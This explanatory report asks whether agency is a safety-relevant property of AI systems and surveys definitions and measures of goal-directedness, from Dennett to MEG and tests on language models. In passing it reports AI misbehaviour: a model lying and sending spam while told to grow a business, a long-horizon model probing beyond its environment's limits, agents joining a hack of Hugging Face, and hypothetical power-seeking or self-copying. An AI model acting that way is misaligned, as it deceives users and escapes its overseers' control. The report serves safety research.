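# Is agency a safety-relevant property of AI systems, and why is it hard to define?

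## The question and the ideas it rests on

In writing about artificial intelligence, agency means roughly the pursuit of goals by choosing actions to suit the circumstances. Much of the case for worrying about advanced AI depends on it. The worry concerns a system that pursues a goal, plans how to achieve it and treats human interference as an obstacle. Most of the argument does not apply to a system without goals and planning, though a very capable one could still do harm through accident or misuse. Researchers have not agreed on what agency is or which systems have it, or on whether it is worth tracking once one knows what a system can do.

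### One model, two uses

A large language model is a program that learns to predict what comes next in text by training on a great deal of it. Further training turns it into an assistant. Its weights, a very long list of numbers, store what it has learned and normally stay fixed once training ends. When someone types a question, the model answers and then stops.

The same weights can also run inside a scaffold, the software that gives a model memory, tools and repeated turns. The scaffold passes the model a task and a list of commands it may use. If the model outputs text that contains a command, the scaffold runs the command, adds the result to a running record, and calls the model again with the longer record. This can go on for hours or days.

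Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an informal trial of this kind. The company gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, a computer with administrator credentials, an email address, $350 and a live iPhone app with 61 users. The instruction was "Grow this business as much as possible, now." Over 24 hours the system made 1,129 tool calls. It ended with 66 users, no new revenue and $250.50, and by the company's account it lied and sent spam. One run by one company is weak evidence of how good such systems are at business, but it does show how much a loose instruction leaves open. The prompt contained no plan, no limit and no indication of how much growth would be enough. The same sentence typed into a chat window would presumably have produced a page of advice.

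The weights did not change, but the model's outputs now had effects in the world, and the results came back as inputs, so a failed attempt could shape the next one. The record let the model continue the task from one step to the next. The model also chose the next step, which the user does in a chat.

Agency may belong to the assembled system, with little or none in the weights alone. Or the weights may already contain a disposition to pursue goals, which the scaffold lets the model act on. The first possibility is a reason to focus on tools and permissions, and the second is a reason to focus on the model itself.

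There is some evidence for each reading. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude model had worked "largely autonomously" for 11 days to produce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that several earlier attempts had fallen short, and that the breakthrough came only after Anthropic gave Claude access to Prove2Me, a software tool that helps AI agents pick the most useful next step. This favours the first reading only weakly, since the attempts may have differed in other ways too. The task was also very exact, because a proof either passes the checker or fails. A system can run for a long time without having loose instructions, and the business trial was more a case of loose instructions than of long running.

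By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company designed to work alone for very long periods. When earlier models reached the limits of the closed environment they ran in, they stopped and returned to the user. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside those limits. The company had trained it for long tasks, so at least some of its persistence was in the weights. The comparison with identical weights in both uses is easy to set up in theory, but much of what companies sell changes the model and the scaffold together.

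### What agency is not

The concept closest to agency is intelligence, which *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes as a flexible capacity to solve problems. Its examples show that either can exist with little or none of the other. AlphaFold performs the very difficult task of predicting protein structures, yet people do not usually call it an agent, because it takes no action beyond making predictions. A sponge larva cannot plan and has only the precursor of a nervous system, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny it some claim to being an agent. They still consider agency and intelligence related, because they argue that acting is a primary way of learning and that intelligence in nature evolved together with agency. If they are right, limiting an AI system's agency without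 reducing its abilities is harder than the AlphaFold example suggests.

Autonomy is freedom from outside control while acting. A driverless taxi goes where its passenger tells it to, but it picks the route and brakes without asking. A system that must wait for a person to approve each command has very little autonomy, but it may pursue its goal as single-mindedly as one that needs no approval.

Consciousness is also a separate matter. Chai and Railton distinguish felt experience from the capacity to represent one's own mental states and use them to guide action. They find little reason at present to attribute felt experience to AI systems, though they admit that it is poorly understood. The safety question can be studied without settling this, because an AI system that carries out a plan to gain control of a power grid does the same damage whether or not it has experiences.

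The industry also uses the term "AI agent" to mean a model in a loop with tools. The term describes how a product is built and leaves open whether it has agency in the disputed sense. For example, a loop that works through a fixed checklist might be called an agent but have hardly any agency.

### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that resources, continued operation and influence are useful for most goals. Money helps both a person who wants to cure a disease and a person who wants to corner the tin market, and both need to stay alive. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro similarly described "basic AI drives", tendencies that would appear in many systems although nobody had built them in. A larger budget, access to more accounts and a run longer than 24 hours would have helped the system with the iPhone app, and would have helped it just as much if it had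 been told to give the app away to schools. The claim covers most goals but not all (winning a game of chess by legal moves requires no money), and it concerns only usefulness. Usefulness leads to power-seeking, meaning attempts to gain or keep influence that designers and users did not intend, only if a system recognizes the advantage and acts on it. How readily that happens is the contested part.

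### Why the question presses now

For most of this debate's history, long-running autonomous systems were hypothetical, but that has changed quickly. OpenAI (2026) reported that before June 2026, coding agents in its research organisation still ran for less total time than people there worked. By mid-August, the organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

Success rates are more informative than running time, since agents could waste most of the time they run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that agents working alone succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI is reporting on its own products, and as Infobae (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan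 casi la mitad de las tareas*, the company itself warned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to hand over. Success also varied widely by type of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Even if the estimates are much too high, people are handing over longer stretches of work and checking fewer of the steps.

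OpenAI paused internal access to its long-running model after seeing failures that its existing tests had not caught. It restored limited access once it had built new tests and a monitor that reviews a whole run instead of single actions. A developer in that position has to decide whether to keep measuring only capability, meaning what a system can do when someone directs it to, or to measure agency separately as well.

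### Four tests for a safety variable

In this report, a safety variable is a property worth measuring and limiting in its own right because it changes the risk a system poses. The term has no standard definition, so the four tests below are provisional and open to dispute.

1. The property raises risk at fixed capability. Take two systems that can do the same things, and the one with more of the property is the more dangerous.
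2. Someone can measure the property before harm occurs.
3. Someone can vary the property without varying capability equally.
4. Narrower properties do not already account for the added risk.

The first test is hard to apply because its result depends on what capability means. A model running in a loop seems more dangerous than the same model in a chat window, but it can also do more, such as spend money and send email. If capability belongs to the whole system, the scaffold has raised capability and agency together, and the comparison can't separate their effects. If capability belongs to the weights, meaning what the model could do in the best available scaffold, then it is the same in both uses and the extra risk must come from something other than capability. People who disagree about whether agency adds danger are sometimes disagreeing about which meaning of capability to use.

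The second test rules out any property that investigators can recognise only after harm has occurred. OpenAI ran a full set of tests and still missed what mattered, because the tests were shorter than the system's actual work. Existing measures have a different weakness. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) suggests using the length of task that a system can complete, about sixteen hours by May 2026, as a stand-in for agency until there is a proper definition. But a system will also score higher on this measure if it becomes more skilled without becoming more agentic.

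The third test depends on the word "equally", because we shouldn't expect agency and capability to be fully independent. If making a system hand back control every hour removed half of its unwanted actions and only a twentieth of its usefulness, the change would be worthwhile, and developers would have a reason to treat agency as something they can adjust. If reducing agency reduced capability by the same proportion, limiting one would amount to limiting the other, and a regulator might as well use the simpler limit.

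The fourth test is the most demanding. The first test requires that expected harm rise with agency while capability stays fixed. The fourth also holds two narrower properties fixed. If changing agency then no longer changes expected harm, those properties accounted for the effect, and agency fails the fourth test even though it passed the first. Agency might be like a car's age, which predicts whether the car will crash but adds little once a mechanic has measured the brakes and tyres.

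Strategic awareness and stability are two good candidates for explaining the risk associated with agency. A system has strategic awareness if its model of the world represents what gaining or keeping power would lead to. It is stable if its goals and plans persist over time, across contexts and under pressure. If these two properties turned out to explain the risk, the long dispute over how to define agency would matter much less for safety, because developers could measure them without settling the definition.

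### Five test cases

The problems with a definition of agency tend to show only when someone applies it to a particular object. *Comparison of terms related to agency*, a wiki page of working notes, lists about twenty systems for testing definitions, including a plant, a bottle cap and natural selection. Five cases, some of them from that list, are enough to show most of the disagreements.

A thermostat senses the temperature and switches the heating on or off, so the room ends up equally warm from many different starting points. This is a minimal form of choosing actions according to circumstances. Levine puts the thermostat at the bottom of a scale of agency and shows that it reaches its "goal" only while the machinery around it stays the same. If its output is wired to an air conditioner instead, a drop in temperature turns on the cooling and the room gets colder still.

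A chess engine looks many moves ahead and is very hard to divert from winning. By some measures, it is the most purely goal-directed of the five systems. It is also harmless, or nearly so, because its calculations include nothing outside the board, not even the switch that turns it off. A definition that ranks systems by how forcefully they steer towards an outcome will put the chess engine near the top, so anyone who wants to use that ranking to measure danger has to explain why such a harmless system ranks so high.

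The third case is a language model answering one question. It has broad knowledge but can act only through words, which can be less restrictive than it seems. Chai and Railton describe assistants in smart glasses that tell the wearer what to do next, watch the result and adjust their instructions. They count these assistants as agents that act on the world indirectly. A person who carries out a chatbot's plan and keeps returning for the next step plays the same role as a scaffold.

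The fourth case is the same model in a long tool-using loop, so the weights match those in the third case but nearly everything else differs. It is also harder to say where the agent begins and ends. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents worked on the eleven-day proof. The agent might be the model, one run of it, or the whole group.

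A company is the fifth case, and the only one with a long record of acquiring resources, resisting closure and lobbying its regulators. Chai and Railton allow that an organised group of agents can itself be capable of agency. A company can keep its aims while every employee is replaceable, and it has no single mind where those aims could be found. Levine argues that large institutions stay roughly in line with human interests partly because they are made up of humans, and that their goals may drift as AI agents take over those humans' jobs. A small version of this problem occurred in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By Levine's account, the goal came from another AI agent, not from a person.

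## Agency as a pattern in behaviour

People explain what thermostats, chess engines and companies do by their goals, even though these systems have almost nothing in common on the inside. They say that a company raised its prices to make more profit, or that a chess engine gave up a bishop to get at the king. One family of definitions builds on this habit and counts a system as an agent to the extent that a goal predicts what it does, whatever its parts are. This approach is convenient for AI because nobody can yet determine a large model's goals from its weights, but anyone with access can watch what it does.

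### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave this idea its best-known form. He distinguished several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance uses the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance relies on what the thing was built to do, as when a person expects an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing how it works. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as if it were a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects it to do whatever would satisfy those wants.

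Predicting a chess computer's next move from the voltages in its circuits would take far longer than the game. A decent player can often guess the move much faster by assuming that the computer knows the position and wants to win. Assuming a goal does not help predict the path of a thrown stone. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out, with an example from Dennett, that Newton's laws explain why the stone follows a parabola, while a wish to reach the ground does not.

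For Dennett, attributing a goal to a system is justified if it is useful for predicting the system's behaviour. This suits safety work, because an operator deciding whether to leave a system unattended mostly needs good predictions. But predictions that work in one setting can fail in another. Someone who has watched a chess engine defend its pawns might wrongly expect it to resist being switched off. It is also unclear what counts as "useful", since an observer with unlimited computing power could predict everything from physics without mentioning goals.

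### Goals against rules

Orseau, McGill and Legg make the comparison exact by having two kinds of hypothesis compete to predict the same behaviour. A "device" hypothesis is a direct rule from what the system observes to what it does. An "agent" hypothesis names a goal and assumes that the system mostly picks the best actions for reaching it, with some rate of error. The observer starts with even odds between the two kinds and then updates by Bayes' rule:

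$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

Here $M_g$ is the average probability that the agent hypotheses assigned to the actions the system took, and $M_d$ is the same average for the device hypotheses. A hypothesis that spreads probability over many possible actions gains little support when one of them occurs.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypotheses, the triangle's next move depended only on its last move and the kind of square in front of it, which still allows about 10<sup>14</sup> different rules. Under the agent hypotheses, its goal was to reach one of the four balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent explanation by about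 940 to one. A clumsy system can also count as an agent on this method. On another run, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, and the odds still favoured the agent explanation by nearly 100,000 to one, because a simple rule would hardly ever have got it there.

Whether a system looks like an agent can depend on what the observer assumes about its goals. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. If each agent hypothesis allowed only one fixed goal, the device explanation fitted better. Once Orseau and colleagues let the goal change occasionally, the agent explanation fitted the same path much better than the device explanation did. An investigator who expects an AI system to have one permanent goal could similarly mistake a system that changes goals for one that has none.

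The result also depends on which device hypotheses the observer allows. If devices can only follow rules based on the next square alone, anything that needs a map looks like an agent. If every possible computer program counts as a device, some devices will contain a planner, and the observer can favour the agent explanation only by a limited margin, however long the observation lasts. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence, calling the definition "relative" in their subtitle and describing the resulting probability as subjective.

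### Agents as systems that would adapt

Both kinds of hypothesis are about what a system did. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that this leaves out what the system would do if its circumstances were different. It gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock's behaviour perfectly fits the goal of stopping the water, but only by accident. If the pipe were wider, the rock would do nothing about it. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it.

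The rock is a weak counterexample to Orseau and colleagues' account, because "it stays where it is" is a simpler explanation than a goal. Kenton and colleagues raise a better objection, about systems with very few options. The description of a single yes-or-no choice is already so short that mentioning a goal can't shorten it.

"Discovering Agents" proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, if its actions had different effects. The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it lands on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time and choosing left gets it 30%. If the experimenter puts the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it should start choosing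 left. If instead the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually lands on the opposite side from the one it chose, it should choose left to land on the right.

The method turns this into a series of experiments:

1. The investigator lists the variables in the situation (the mouse's choice, its position, whether it gets the cheese) and, for each one, the mechanism that sets its value.
2. They change one mechanism at a time, hold the others fixed, and record whether the mouse's way of choosing changes.
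3. They cut the link between the choice and everything that follows from it. If the mouse still responds to the change, it was not responding for the sake of the consequences.
4. They cut the link between a possible goal and whatever comes after it. If the mouse goes on adapting, it values that thing for itself.

The last step separates ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops caring how slippery the ice is, which shows that position was only a means. This step would help AI safety investigators learn whether a system that gathers money or computing power pursues it for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the right agents and goals, but the proof assumes that every agent responds optimally and that the investigator can change any mechanism at will. Investigators can sometimes make such changes freely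 in a simulation, but not in the world where a deployed AI system acts.

The word "learn" also matters, because a change that the mouse never finds out about will not alter its behaviour, and the same is true of a person. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a policy a computer has learned by trial and error is generally not an agent once training ends, because it will not change again, but that the training process and the policy together are an agent. Language models complicate this, since a model with fixed weights can still respond to new information in its prompt. An investigator could tell a model that a certain command now deletes files instead of copying them, and see whether the model stops using it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases what it calls functional agency on the causal definition, and leaves aside whether the system has experiences.

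### Measuring how well a goal predicts

The causal definition sorts systems into agents and non-agents, with nothing in between. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) also object in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that the result depends on which variables the modeller labels as mechanisms. They draw the mouse's situation with and without these labels, and the method finds an agent only in the labelled diagram, although both diagrams describe essentially the same situation.

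Their alternative, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, returns to Dennett's question of how well a goal predicts behaviour, and answers it with a number. For a policy $\pi$ and a utility function $\mathcal{U}$, which assigns a value to each outcome, the definition is:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi)=\max_{\pi^{\text{maxent}}\in\Pi^{\text{maxent}}_{\mathcal{U}}}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log\pi^{\text{maxent}}(D\mid \mathbf{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

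$D$ is a decision, $\mathbf{Pa}_D$ is what the system observes when making it, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options available. The set $\Pi^{\text{maxent}}_{\mathcal{U}}$ contains models of how something pursuing $\mathcal{U}$ might behave at every level of competence. For each achievable level of success, it includes the behaviour with the most entropy, or randomness, that achieves exactly that level. Choosing the most random behaviour avoids building in assumptions beyond the goal itself. The formula measures how well the best of these models predicts the real behaviour, minus how well pure guessing would have done.

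Suppose the mouse can see which side the cheese is on and makes one choice, to go towards it or away from it. If it goes to the cheese 90% of the time, the best model gives that choice a probability of 0.9. That model's average log-probability is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or about −0.325. Guessing with a coin gives ln 0.5, or about −0.693. The difference is 0.368 nats. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and one fair coin flip carries 0.693 nats.

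| Goes to the cheese | Best goal model's average log-probability | A coin's | MEG in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.500 | −0.693 | 0.193 |
| 90% | −0.325 | −0.693 | 0.368 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.693 | 0.693 |

The last ten percentage points of the mouse's success rate add nearly as much to its MEG score as the first forty. This is because MEG measures evidence for a goal, and chance is a much less plausible explanation for a mouse that never misses than for one that occasionally does. Doubling the utility function leaves the score unchanged, as it should, since the units of utility are arbitrary.

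A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.368. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success, and note that anyone who prefers can give the score a negative sign. The unsigned version has some appeal for safety purposes, because a system that reliably works against its operator's goal is at least as worrying as one that reliably pursues it.

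MEG is again based only on the system's behaviour under the conditions in which it is observed. A mouse that heads for the cheese by reflex scores the full 0.693, even if it would still set off in the same direction after the experimenter had rigged the floor to carry it the other way. Kenton and colleagues' test would detect this failure to adapt. MacDermott and colleagues regard this limitation as the main drawback of their measure, and suggest also computing it under deliberately changed conditions.

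A high MEG score for an outcome also doesn't show whether the system pursues that outcome for its own sake or as a means to another. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, the system must score at least as high for the nearer outcome. An investigator can therefore find some evidence of a goal about next week by measuring MEG for tomorrow's outcomes.

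### Missing cheese and immovable stones

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue against this approach using variations on the mouse example. In one, there is no cheese in the maze. Every route is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse wandering at random does as well as one trying its best. They conclude that the definition would count any system as directed towards anything outside its influence. In another, a stone replaces the mouse. The stone cannot move, so its behaviour is also the best it can do, and under the definition it seems to be as directed towards the cheese as anything in its place could be.

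A proof by MacDermott and colleagues covers both cases. It shows that a system's MEG for a utility function is zero if the system's decisions have no effect on the things that function depends on. All policies then bring the same expected utility, and the most random policy that achieves it is to choose uniformly at random. This is also the baseline that MEG compares against, so the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard partly accept this, but reply that zero is also the highest score available in such a case, so strictly speaking all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but it matters only if the score is read as a fraction of the possible maximum. Zero is the right score for a stone if the score is read as an amount of evidence.

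Other definitions count more systems as agents. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether an observer can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about a partly hidden world and as choices based on those beliefs. On their account, even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as acting, though these "actions" exist only in the interpretation.

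A mouse that searches every corner of an empty maze for cheese seems strongly goal-directed, but it scores zero because nothing it does there can get it cheese. Something similar could happen with an AI system in a sealed test environment. If the system would copy its own weights to another computer given the chance, but nothing it does in the test can bring that about, its measured goal-directedness towards copying itself is zero until someone opens a connection. The causal definition handles such cases better because it depends on what the system would do if its actions had other effects. To use it, though, the investigator has to create those effects or simulate them convincingly.

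Rajcic and Søgaard also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. They suspect that the verdict depends on how the modeller sets the problem up, and they are partly right. If the only thing of value is ending up in the black hole, MEG is still zero, since both directions lead there. If the modeller also records which route the mouse took, a goal about routes may fit its behaviour well.

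### How finely to describe a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that there is no general way to tell a goal from a slightly more detailed version of it, and that in practice such ambiguities pile up. A mouse going after a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. The same problem arises with GPT-5.6 Sol, which a company told to grow its app business. A system pursuing revenue, user numbers or merely the appearance of progress might have done many of the same things for the first few hours.

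An experiment in MacDermott and colleagues' paper shows how large the effect can be. On a four-by-ten grid, a simulated walker had to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blew it off course. With a goal area of one square, the best policy scored 37.8 nats. When they enlarged the area to four squares, the best policy scored 18.9, because doing well had become easier and so was weaker evidence of trying. But the walker still headed for the nearest part of the goal area. When they used a small neural network to search for the goal that best fitted this behaviour, the score was about 35.4. The behaviour was therefore much stronger evidence of a narrow goal that nobody had set than of the broad goal for which the policy was optimal.

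Any system that always does the same thing in the same circumstances gets a perfect score for goal-directedness if its goal is taken to be doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring only goals about the state of the world and leaving out the system's own actions. A language model's actions are the text it produces, so they accept that measuring how far it is directed towards that text would reveal very little.

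A better reply to Rajcic and Søgaard is to change the situation and see how the behaviour changes. An experimenter who wants to know whether the mouse is after this piece of cheese or any cheese can swap the piece for another. Such tests can't rule out every finer description of the goal, but they can rule out the ones that matter for a decision. Someone worried about an AI agent with access to a bank account needs to know whether it would commit fraud to raise revenue, but not exactly how it conceives of revenue. Rajcic and Søgaard accept measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, provided that users state the assumptions behind them. They deny that such measures reveal an objective property of the system, but Dennett's approach was never meant to reveal one. The later comparison of definitions discusses why the verdict depends on the observer's framework.

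The last objection concerns systems that react to one another. Suppose two mice want the same cheese and each watches where the other goes. If one walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell, and the other has to guess which before choosing. The diagram of causes now contains a loop, and the standard single-agent calculation no longer works. Game theory can handle small cases by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

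Kenton and colleagues' method can identify more than one agent. In a common training set-up, one component, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how good each action is. The method identifies both as agents, with different goals. A modeller who drew the critic as the only agent would wrongly conclude that the system was not trying to influence its reward. Treating the actor and critic together as one agent also gives the right answer, with less detail. It may be most practical to treat the hundreds of AI agents that attacked Hugging Face as one agent too, although this would not show which of them started the attack or which would have stopped if left alone.

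### The thermostat and the chess engine

Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case because its behaviour can be described about equally simply as following a rule ("turn on the heating when it is too cold") or pursuing a goal ("keep the room near the chosen temperature"). Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat by itself is not an agent, because it would go on sending the same signals if it were wired to a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the wiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues think simple systems in general get much of their goal-directedness from whoever or whatever made them.

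Orseau and colleagues discuss one part of AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go: a neural network that can choose a strong move without looking ahead. Describing the network as a device takes an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" takes four words, so their approach strongly favours taking the intentional stance towards it. Under the causal definition the network is not an agent, because after training it would play the same moves even if winning and losing were swapped. A chess engine that reads the rules as an input and works out the consequences of each move would adapt to new rules, so it counts as an agent. The causal definition can therefore classify two engines of equal strength differently, depending on how they choose their moves.

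MEG gives both the thermostat and the engine high scores, but the numbers are hard to compare. A chess engine making forty moves, with thirty legal options each time, could score at most about 136 nats. A thermostat that makes one on-or-off decision a minute could score nearly 1,000 nats in a day if one option is clearly right each time. Because the total grows with the number of decisions, it can't be used directly to rank systems by how agentic they are, let alone how dangerous they are. An exact score for the chess engine would also require computing perfect play, which nobody can do.

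MEG does better at explaining why the chess engine is harmless. Investigators choose which outcomes to measure, so they can test how far the engine's moves are directed at keeping it switched on or acquiring more computing power. The moves affect neither, so the engine scores zero for both, however strongly it plays. A safety measure built on MEG would need a list of outcomes that matter, like these, and its usefulness would depend heavily on that list.

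### Tests on language models

With language models, a further problem is that failure has two possible causes. A model that does a task badly may not be pursuing the goal, or it may be pursuing it and lack the skill. Most measures, MEG included, mix the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate them by defining goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score compares three levels of average performance:

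$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual performance}-\text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of capabilities}-\text{random performance}}$$

Suppose that random choices produce a tower 15 cm high, that a model's measuring skill would allow 18 cm if it used that skill fully, and that it actually builds 17 cm. It scores two thirds. A model with poor measuring skill could build a lower tower and still score 1 by doing the best it can. (For the stone that "wants" cheese, full use of its capabilities is no better than chance, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no answer.)

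The tests used a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of about 10%. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Another gave the heights in advance and asked for two towers as nearly equal as possible. In a harder version, the model had to carry out its plan while the simulation sometimes changed its actions at random or inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The hardest version also added the noisy measurements. To find out what each model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested the component skills separately, such as estimating the height of a single block, and then simulated how well a model with exactly those skills would do on the whole task.

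The experiment covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs of each task for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall from a perfect score was small enough to be due to chance. Models typically failed by taking too few measurements. Those that estimated a block's height well when this was the whole task did so less carefully when it was only the first step of a longer one. Motivational prompts helped only somewhat. The goal-directedness scores were fairly consistent across tasks and differed from task performance, which suggests that they capture something beyond skill.

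However, the component tests don't measure the ability to hold a long task together. A model that measures well and plans well but loses track when it has to do both will look unwilling when it may simply be unable. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and the experiment left out reasoning models because they often made up the simulation's replies instead of waiting for them. The results are therefore weak evidence about systems that now work for days. The method will stay useful for longer, and it fits the requirement that a safety variable should differ between systems of equal capability. But it measures how far a model applies itself to the task the user has set. A model that neglected that task to pursue another goal would get a low score, even though it might be the most dangerous of the eight.

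Detecting goals that nobody has assigned probably requires looking inside the model. In an early attempt, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) started from the idea that a goal-directed policy should look nearly optimal for a sparse reward, meaning one that only a few states of the world provide. Earning such a reward usually takes planning over many steps. They measured how much more likely a policy was under a process that produced good policies for sparse rewards than under one that produced, for example, random policies.

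In small artificial environments with ten states and four actions, a simple classifier could distinguish optimised policies from random ones. The most informative sign was whether the policy stayed in one place, and the next was how many other states it kept within reach. This fits the idea that keeping options open is useful for many goals. Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, on mathematics problems. Some versions learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in each answer, and others from a single token chosen at random. A classifier given the models' activations, the internal signals they produce while running, could usually distinguish the versions, and it still worked on a second set of problems. But learning from one token per answer is very different from having a far-sighted goal. The experiment shows that this difference in training can be detected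 in the activations, but not whether the detected difference has anything to do with pursuing goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such probes can work, because different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and tried to tell from the weights alone which task a network had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. This result is a fair reason for caution about comparing the weights of separately trained networks. It applies less to the activations of a single model, because an investigator can learn what those activations mean by watching how they change with the situation.

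Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) took that approach in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, testing GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model with public weights. They gave the model a complete map of a grid as text, and it had to move to a goal square one step at a time. They ran it ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model was responding to the task rather than to a quirk of the layout.

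When the model needed a key to unlock a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When the experimenters removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that training had taught the model to associate keys with progress in games. A goal plus a habit describes this behaviour better than a single goal does. An observer who saw only the runs with the door would have had no reason to suspect the habit.

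They then trained a small neural network to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its activations. The network identified around 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions, but its reconstruction of the walls was imprecise. They used these reconstructed maps to check whether the model's wrong moves made sense given what it seemed to believe. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. If the maps are accurate, more than half of the apparent lapses in goal-directedness happened because the model was mistaken about where things were.

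That is the most interesting finding in the study, but it calls for caution. Across all moves, the model's choices fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one, at about 87% against 82.5%. If the reconstructions captured the beliefs that drove its behaviour, its choices should have fitted the reconstructed grid better. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing each blurred map to one position for the model and one for the goal. The fit improved when they allowed several candidate positions, but with more candidates almost any move will look sensible for at least one of them.

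The same activations contained some information about what the model would do next. A probe could predict the model's next move 41.5% of the time before it began its written reasoning and 66.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% by chance. Predictions of the next five moves together were right about 7% of the time, far above the 0.1% expected by chance but too rarely to be much use for monitoring the system. Accuracy in recovering the map fell from about 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it.

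To test whether these internal signals steer the model, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of them with signals from a run in which the goal or the model was in a different place. At the positions where the probes had read the map, changing a single layer had no effect. The model's choices shifted only when the researchers changed every layer at once, and only at the part of the input describing the grid or just before the model named its move. The probes can read a rough map and a short plan, but nobody has yet shown that the map or plan causes the model's choices.

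## Optimisers, and what it means to resemble one

Many safety arguments concern optimisers, systems that search for, or reliably steer towards, outcomes that rank high on some criterion. A system can do either without the other, and the main definitions of an optimiser differ even on whether a thermostat is one.

### Search, steering and beating chance

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A satnav that compares routes by travel time qualifies. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser, even though it reliably keeps water in a bottle, because the cap's designer did the searching and the cap itself does none. Most image classifiers aren't optimisers either,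 because the training process searched for weights that produce few errors and the finished network only applies them. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called this definition "very mechanistic" and mentioned Dennett's intentional stance among the alternatives.

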